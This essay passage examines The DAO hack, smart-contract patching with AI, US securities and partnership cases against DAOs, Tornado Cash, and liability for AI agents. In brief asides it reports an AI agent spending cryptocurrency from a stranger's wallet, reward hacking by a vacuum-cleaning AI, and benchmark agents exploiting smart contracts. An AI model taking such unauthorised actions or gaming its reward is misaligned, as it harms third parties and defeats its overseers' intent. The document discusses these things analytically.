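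Other defenders concede more. BreakerMag's *Bruce Schneier Is Right About Blockchain's Biggest Flaw* (2019) used The DAO as its main example and agreed that automated systems need human judgment behind them. But it compared smart contracts to vending machines, which are useful even though people have to repair them and refund customers. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued similarly in 2022 that a blockchain can have a governance system on top that allows reversals. In *On the Dangers of Cryptocurrencies and the Uselessness of Blockchain* (2022), Schneier did not dispute this but replied that a blockchain with governance, regulation and trusted intermediaries has lost its claimed advantage over ordinary systems.

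The two sides agree that people must sometimes overrule the code, but disagree about whether the blockchain is still worth having. The DAO case partly supports the blockchain's defenders, because people did overrule the code and most investors got their money back. But *Smart contracts beyond the age of innocence* (Bentham's Gaze, 2016), published on the day of the attack, described a hard fork as a last resort and suggested that contracts holding significant assets should include outside, possibly social, safeguards from the start. Human judgment also takes time. The DAO's 27-day lock happened to provide that time, but few later targets have had a similar delay.

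Schneier's second proposal, faster patching, depends on AI helping defenders as well as attackers. He expects developers will eventually use AI to find flaws before they release software, and that legislators could check a bill for loopholes in the same way. The developers of the cryptocurrency Zcash had hired the security researcher Taylor Hornby to look for flaws, and in May 2026 Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find a critical one that would have let an attacker create coins from nothing. The developers fixed it, but the affected part of the system dated from 2022 and hid transaction details by design, so nobody could tell whether someone had already used the flaw.

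Schneier warned that the transition would be dangerous because attackers would turn the same tools on old code that nobody could patch. Many smart contracts can never be patched. Of the 541 cases that Huang and colleagues collected, only 153 involved upgradeable contracts, and the researchers could test patches on just 94. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9% of those cases, but only 23.4% also left legitimate transactions working. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks but preserved legitimate use in only 1.1%, which suggests that most of them broke the contract. Making a contract upgradeable also creates a risk, because whoever controls the upgrades could rewrite the contract to take the money.

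### Where the analogy fails

No AI took part in the attack on The DAO. A person found a flaw in a fixed program and wrote another program to exploit it. The AI Incident Database nevertheless lists the case as *Incident 50*, in an entry alleging that The DAO "developed and deployed an AI system". The entry lists "user votes" as the supposed system's data inputs and classifies the failure as one of specification, meaning that the system did not behave as its designers intended. That reasonably describes splitDAO, but it would also describe almost any software bug. According to one of the database's notes, it is unclear whether any AI was involved. An automated classification on the same page lists AI as the main cause and the harm as unintentional, although a person caused it on purpose.

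The roles also differ. The DAO's attacker was an outsider who understood what the split was for and ignored it. In reward hacking, the exploiter is the designer's own system, which may have no representation of what the designer wanted. The programmer whose vacuum drove backwards could change the reward and retrain the AI. Slock.it had no such control over the attacker and could not change The DAO's code without a vote. The agents in SCONE-bench are closer to the DAO attacker because they also exploited smart contracts, though on someone else's instructions.

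## Who answers for code that nobody owns?

The DAO's website promised an organisation run by "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code". Christoph Jentzsch was more careful in his white paper, warning that the legal status of DAOs was still under debate. Some people thought autonomous code could operate outside any legal system, while others thought that people or their companies had to own or run it. Jentzsch did not guess who was right, and told users that they used the code at their own risk.

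In 2016 nobody had to settle the question, because the hard fork refunded most investors before they needed to sue. Regulators and courts have taken it up since, mostly in cases about other DAOs. Some have looked for responsibility among the people who built and promoted the code, and others among the members who voted on it. One appeals court ruled that the code in its case had no owner.

### The people behind the code

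On 25 July 2017 the SEC published a report on The DAO's token sale. Anyone who sells securities in the United States must register the sale with the SEC and disclose information about the business, unless an exemption applies. DAO tokens didn't look like shares or bonds, so the SEC had to work out whether they were securities.

It used the Howey test, named after a 1946 Supreme Court case about plots in a Florida orange grove. The buyers relied on the seller's company to tend the trees and share out the proceeds. The SEC and CFTC's *Application of the Federal Securities Laws to Certain Types of Crypto Assets* (2026) restates the test, under which an investment contract is an investment of money in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profits from the efforts of others. An investment contract is a security whatever the seller calls it.

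Most of the test was easy to apply. Buyers had paid in ether, which counts as money for this purpose, and had pooled it in a fund that was supposed to earn returns. The difficult part was whether those returns would come from "the efforts of others", because token holders voted on every investment and so appeared to run the business themselves.

The SEC thought The DAO depended mainly on the work of Slock.it and the people it had chosen as curators. Slock.it's founders had written the code, promoted the fund and presented themselves as experts investors could rely on. The curators kept a whitelist of the addresses that could receive The DAO's ether. They were meant to check that each proposal came from an identifiable person or organisation and that its code was what the proposer claimed.

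Nothing limited the curators to those checks. They decided which proposals reached a vote and in what order, and they could apply their own criteria. One announced that his criteria would include his personal ethics. A curator could also halve the required turnout every other week. Holders could propose replacing a curator, but the existing curators controlled whether that proposal reached a vote.

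Token holders had much less power. They were scattered and used pseudonyms, so they could not easily find one another and organise. A proposal also might not include enough information for them to judge it. The SEC compared their votes to those of shareholders in a large company, who have a say but don't manage the business.

The test depends on what buyers could reasonably expect when they paid, and Slock.it had told them to expect expert help. That matters even if, as Slock.it's defenders could argue, the curators only blocked proposals and never picked investments, and any holder could leave through a split without the curators' approval. When someone reported the re-entrancy flaw in June 2016, Slock.it assessed the danger and wrote a repair.

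The best argument for holding such people responsible is that they know the code, chose to offer it to the public, and can be found. The SEC treated The DAO as the issuer of the tokens, but a program could hardly have registered them, because US law requires an issuer's senior officers and most of its directors, or people doing similar jobs, to sign the registration statement. The SEC (2017) also warned in its press release that people who take part in an unregistered offering may be liable.

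The SEC brought no charges, though, and said it was making no findings of violations. No court tested its reasoning. The report covered the sale of the tokens, not the attack, so the SEC didn't decide whether Slock.it, the curators or anyone else owed investors for the lost ether. Registration would have forced Slock.it to disclose more about the risks, but it would not have fixed the bug in splitDAO.

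The SEC has since become friendlier to crypto. Its March 2026 interpretation, issued with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, describes the 2017 report without rejecting it and keeps the Howey test, which binds the agency anyway. The interpretation expressly replaces a 2019 staff framework. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Issues Interpretive Guidance on Application of Federal Securities Laws* (2026) says it also supersedes any earlier statements by the SEC or its staff "on these topics". The 2017 report therefore remains a worked example of the Howey test, but the 2026 interpretation probably prevails where the two conflict.

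They probably don't conflict over The DAO. The 2026 interpretation separates a token from the promises its issuer makes when selling it. A token that isn't itself a security can be sold under an investment contract and later stop being subject to it, for instance once the issuer has kept its promises. DAO tokens carried a share in the fund's profits, and the promised work had barely begun when the attack happened. In August 2026 the SEC also proposed two registration exemptions for crypto sales, one for up to $5 million over four years and another for up to $75 million, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026). The DAO raised about twice the higher limit.

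### The members

In most US states, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a general partnership, even if they never meant to. Each partner can be personally liable for all the partnership's debts. Shareholders avoid this because they own part of a registered company, but many DAOs never register one.

The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO began with an ordinary company, bZeroX, which ran a trading platform on Ethereum. The company held administrator keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move users' funds. In August 2021 it transferred control to a DAO, and the platform kept offering the same trades and charging fees. Latham & Watkins' *What's Next for DAOs in the Wake of the Ooki Decision* (2023) quotes the CFTC's allegation that the founders wanted to make the platform "enforcement-proof".

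A DAO has no office where anyone can deliver a lawsuit. The CFTC sent its lawsuit against Ooki DAO through a help chat box on the DAO's website and posted it on the DAO's forum, and later served the two founders as token holders. Nobody appeared for the DAO, but four industry groups filed arguments that it was not an association that could be sued.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO* (2023), Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the law applies to any "person", which includes associations. He held that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association based on the facts in the complaint, which he had to assume were true because the DAO had defaulted. The judgment ended the case and imposed a $643,542 penalty and permanent trading and registration bans (CFTC, 2023).

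Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* pointed out that a default judgment carries limited weight as a precedent. Members also had a reason to stay away, since anyone who defended the DAO in court risked being identified as a member and held personally liable. Holding members liable can therefore leave a court with only one side's account of the facts.

The CFTC counted token holders as members only if they had voted with their tokens. Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, partly because she thought this would discourage people from taking part in governance. Under the CFTC's definition, a DAO token holder would have become a member by voting against a reckless proposal but not by ignoring it.

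A private lawsuit against the same DAO more directly addresses who owes the victims of a hack. In November 2021 a hacker tricked a bZx developer with a phishing email and stole about $55 million. Users sued for negligence, and in March 2023 a federal court in San Diego let the claim proceed on the theory that the DAO was a general partnership of its token holders. Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* describes the court as apparently the first to consider a DAO's status under state law in any depth. The court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so it considered only whether the claim would be valid if the users' allegations were true.

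*Samuels v. Lido DAO* tests the theory against wealthier members. Lido pools people's ether and uses it to help validate Ethereum transactions in return for rewards. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens on an exchange, lost money, and sued over the sale of unregistered securities. According to Midpage's *Samuels v. Lido DAO*, the defendants argued that Lido DAO was only software and couldn't be sued.

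In November 2024 Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) explains that he refused to dismiss the case against the DAO and three of its institutional investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly. He found it plausible that the three were general partners, but dismissed the claims against a fourth investor. Whether the three were partners depends on evidence about what they did, and no later ruling on that point appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

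The case for holding members liable is strongest for investors who can steer a DAO and stand to profit from it. Member liability would have worked badly for The DAO, because the attacker took the members' own ether. Treating it as a partnership would have made the victims liable for one another's losses.

Treating token holders as general partners is also hard to reconcile with the SEC's reasoning. The SEC found that DAO tokens were securities because their holders had little control. General partners normally share control, so courts rarely treat their stakes as securities. Samuels avoids the contradiction by separating the large investors, who allegedly ran Lido, from ordinary buyers like himself. A court could have done the same with The DAO's largest holders, though they had even less to run because the fund never made an investment.

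### Code with no owner

Both approaches assume that someone still controls the software or shares in its profits. Tornado Cash became a test of what happens when people give up control. It is a mixer, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides where money came from. A user pays ether into a shared pool, receives a secret key, and later uses the key to withdraw the same amount to a different account. Anyone watching the blockchain can see the deposits and withdrawals but can't easily match them.

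Tornado Cash's developers could at first update its pool contracts, but in 2020 they permanently removed this ability in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. North Korean hackers later used Tornado Cash to launder stolen money. In 2022 the US Treasury put it on the sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it, and six users sued the Treasury.

The Treasury's power came from a 1977 law that lets the president block "property" in which a foreign person has an interest. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because property must be capable of being owned. An owner can typically control a thing and keep others from using it. Nobody could do either with these contracts, and even the sanctions hadn't stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

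The Treasury argued that smart contracts were property because its regulations defined property to include contracts and services. The court replied that a contract needs at least two parties, and someone who uses an unchangeable program has no counterparty. A lower court had compared the pools to a vending machine, which makes a standing offer to anyone with a coin, but a vending machine has an owner who can restock it or unplug it. The court also rejected the services argument because it saw the code as a tool for providing a service.

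The court acknowledged that this left a gap and said it was for Congress to fill. In March 2025 the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list. The following month the district court declared the designation unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it.

The court ruled narrowly, without deciding whether Tornado Cash was an "entity", whether it had an interest in the contracts, or whether its developers were liable. People can still be punished for what they built or did, even if they no longer own the result. Before the ruling, in May 2024, a Dutch court convicted one of the developers, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering, and he appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted another, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions violations.

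BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* observes that many DAOs keep some control over their software, and that the court's reasoning would seem not to protect them. Members of The DAO, for example, could not edit its code, but they could vote to move the fund's ether into a new contract. Even the Tornado Cash pools are unchangeable only under Ethereum's current rules. The 2016 hard fork moved ether out of contracts that no single person could alter, so code that nobody can change alone can sometimes be overridden if thousands of people agree.

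### Companies run by algorithms

Another response is to give such software a legal identity. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that US law already allowed this by accident. Someone would form a limited liability company (LLC), sign an operating agreement that binds the company to follow an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The company could still own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued without any members. A widely copied model statute dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Bayern thought the operating agreement could override that rule.

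The arrangement would be a hack in Schneier's sense, since no legislature meant to create companies without people. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes on AI, disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes, and no court appears to have ruled on it. Still, legal recognition would help people harmed by the software, because they could sue a named defendant with a bank account and wouldn't need to prove that thousands of strangers were partners.

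Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted that the method could work and found it alarming. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people, because nobody inside them fears prison. He also doubted that a ban would work, because governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company facing a strict rule can move to a state or country that competes for its fees.

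The obvious remedy is to require that identified people control every DAO. Courts would then know whom to summon, and someone could stop the software. Wyoming adopted a weaker condition in 2021, when it let a DAO managed by an algorithm register as an LLC only if its smart contracts could be updated. Since 2024, the state has also let larger nonprofit DAOs become legal entities whose members are not liable for the DAO's debts merely because they are members.

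Requiring human control has drawbacks. Users often choose code that nobody can rewrite, because whoever held that power could misuse it or be forced to use it. The requirement would also be hardest to enforce where it mattered most, because anyone can put a contract on Ethereum without registering it. And naming someone in charge helps only if that person can intervene in time. The DAO's curators were identified people with considerable power over payments, but the attack bypassed them because it went through a split.

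### Liability for AI agents

AI agents raise the same questions because they can also hold money and act without someone approving each step. In *Blockchain and the Law* (2018), Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright discuss The DAO alongside the more distant possibility of organisations that software runs without human managers. They expect it to be hard to find a responsible party for such an organisation, but they argue that governments could still regulate people such as software developers and the miners who process transactions. The hard fork supports their argument because it needed the miners' cooperation.

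In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch sees less need for new legal ideas. He argues that ordinary tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, can already deal with developers and with the people who put agents to use. Contrary to the usual objection, someone can be at fault even when an AI acts unpredictably, because negligence generally depends on whether a defendant should have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not its exact course. A company that gives an agent access to payment systems can foresee unauthorised payments even if it can't predict which account the agent will use.

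Some legislatures have moved in the same direction. Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. The European Union's revised product liability directive, due to cover products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect even if the maker wasn't careless. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, and much ownerless code is released that way.

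Tort law looks adequate for the incidents that have occurred so far. The agents in the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had known developers, so the open questions were about fault, such as what safeguards the developer should have had and how much responsibility falls on whoever assigned the task. When an OpenAI model spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, nobody had to ask whether the model was a partnership or a piece of property. These incidents therefore test liability rules much more than they test how the law treats code without an owner.

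A harder case would be an agent that someone launched anonymously, gave its own funds and then abandoned. Herbosch's approach would still make that person liable in principle, since giving up control of a dangerous thing doesn't excuse releasing it. But the injured person would first have to identify whoever launched the agent, and The DAO's attacker still hasn't been conclusively identified after more than ten years.
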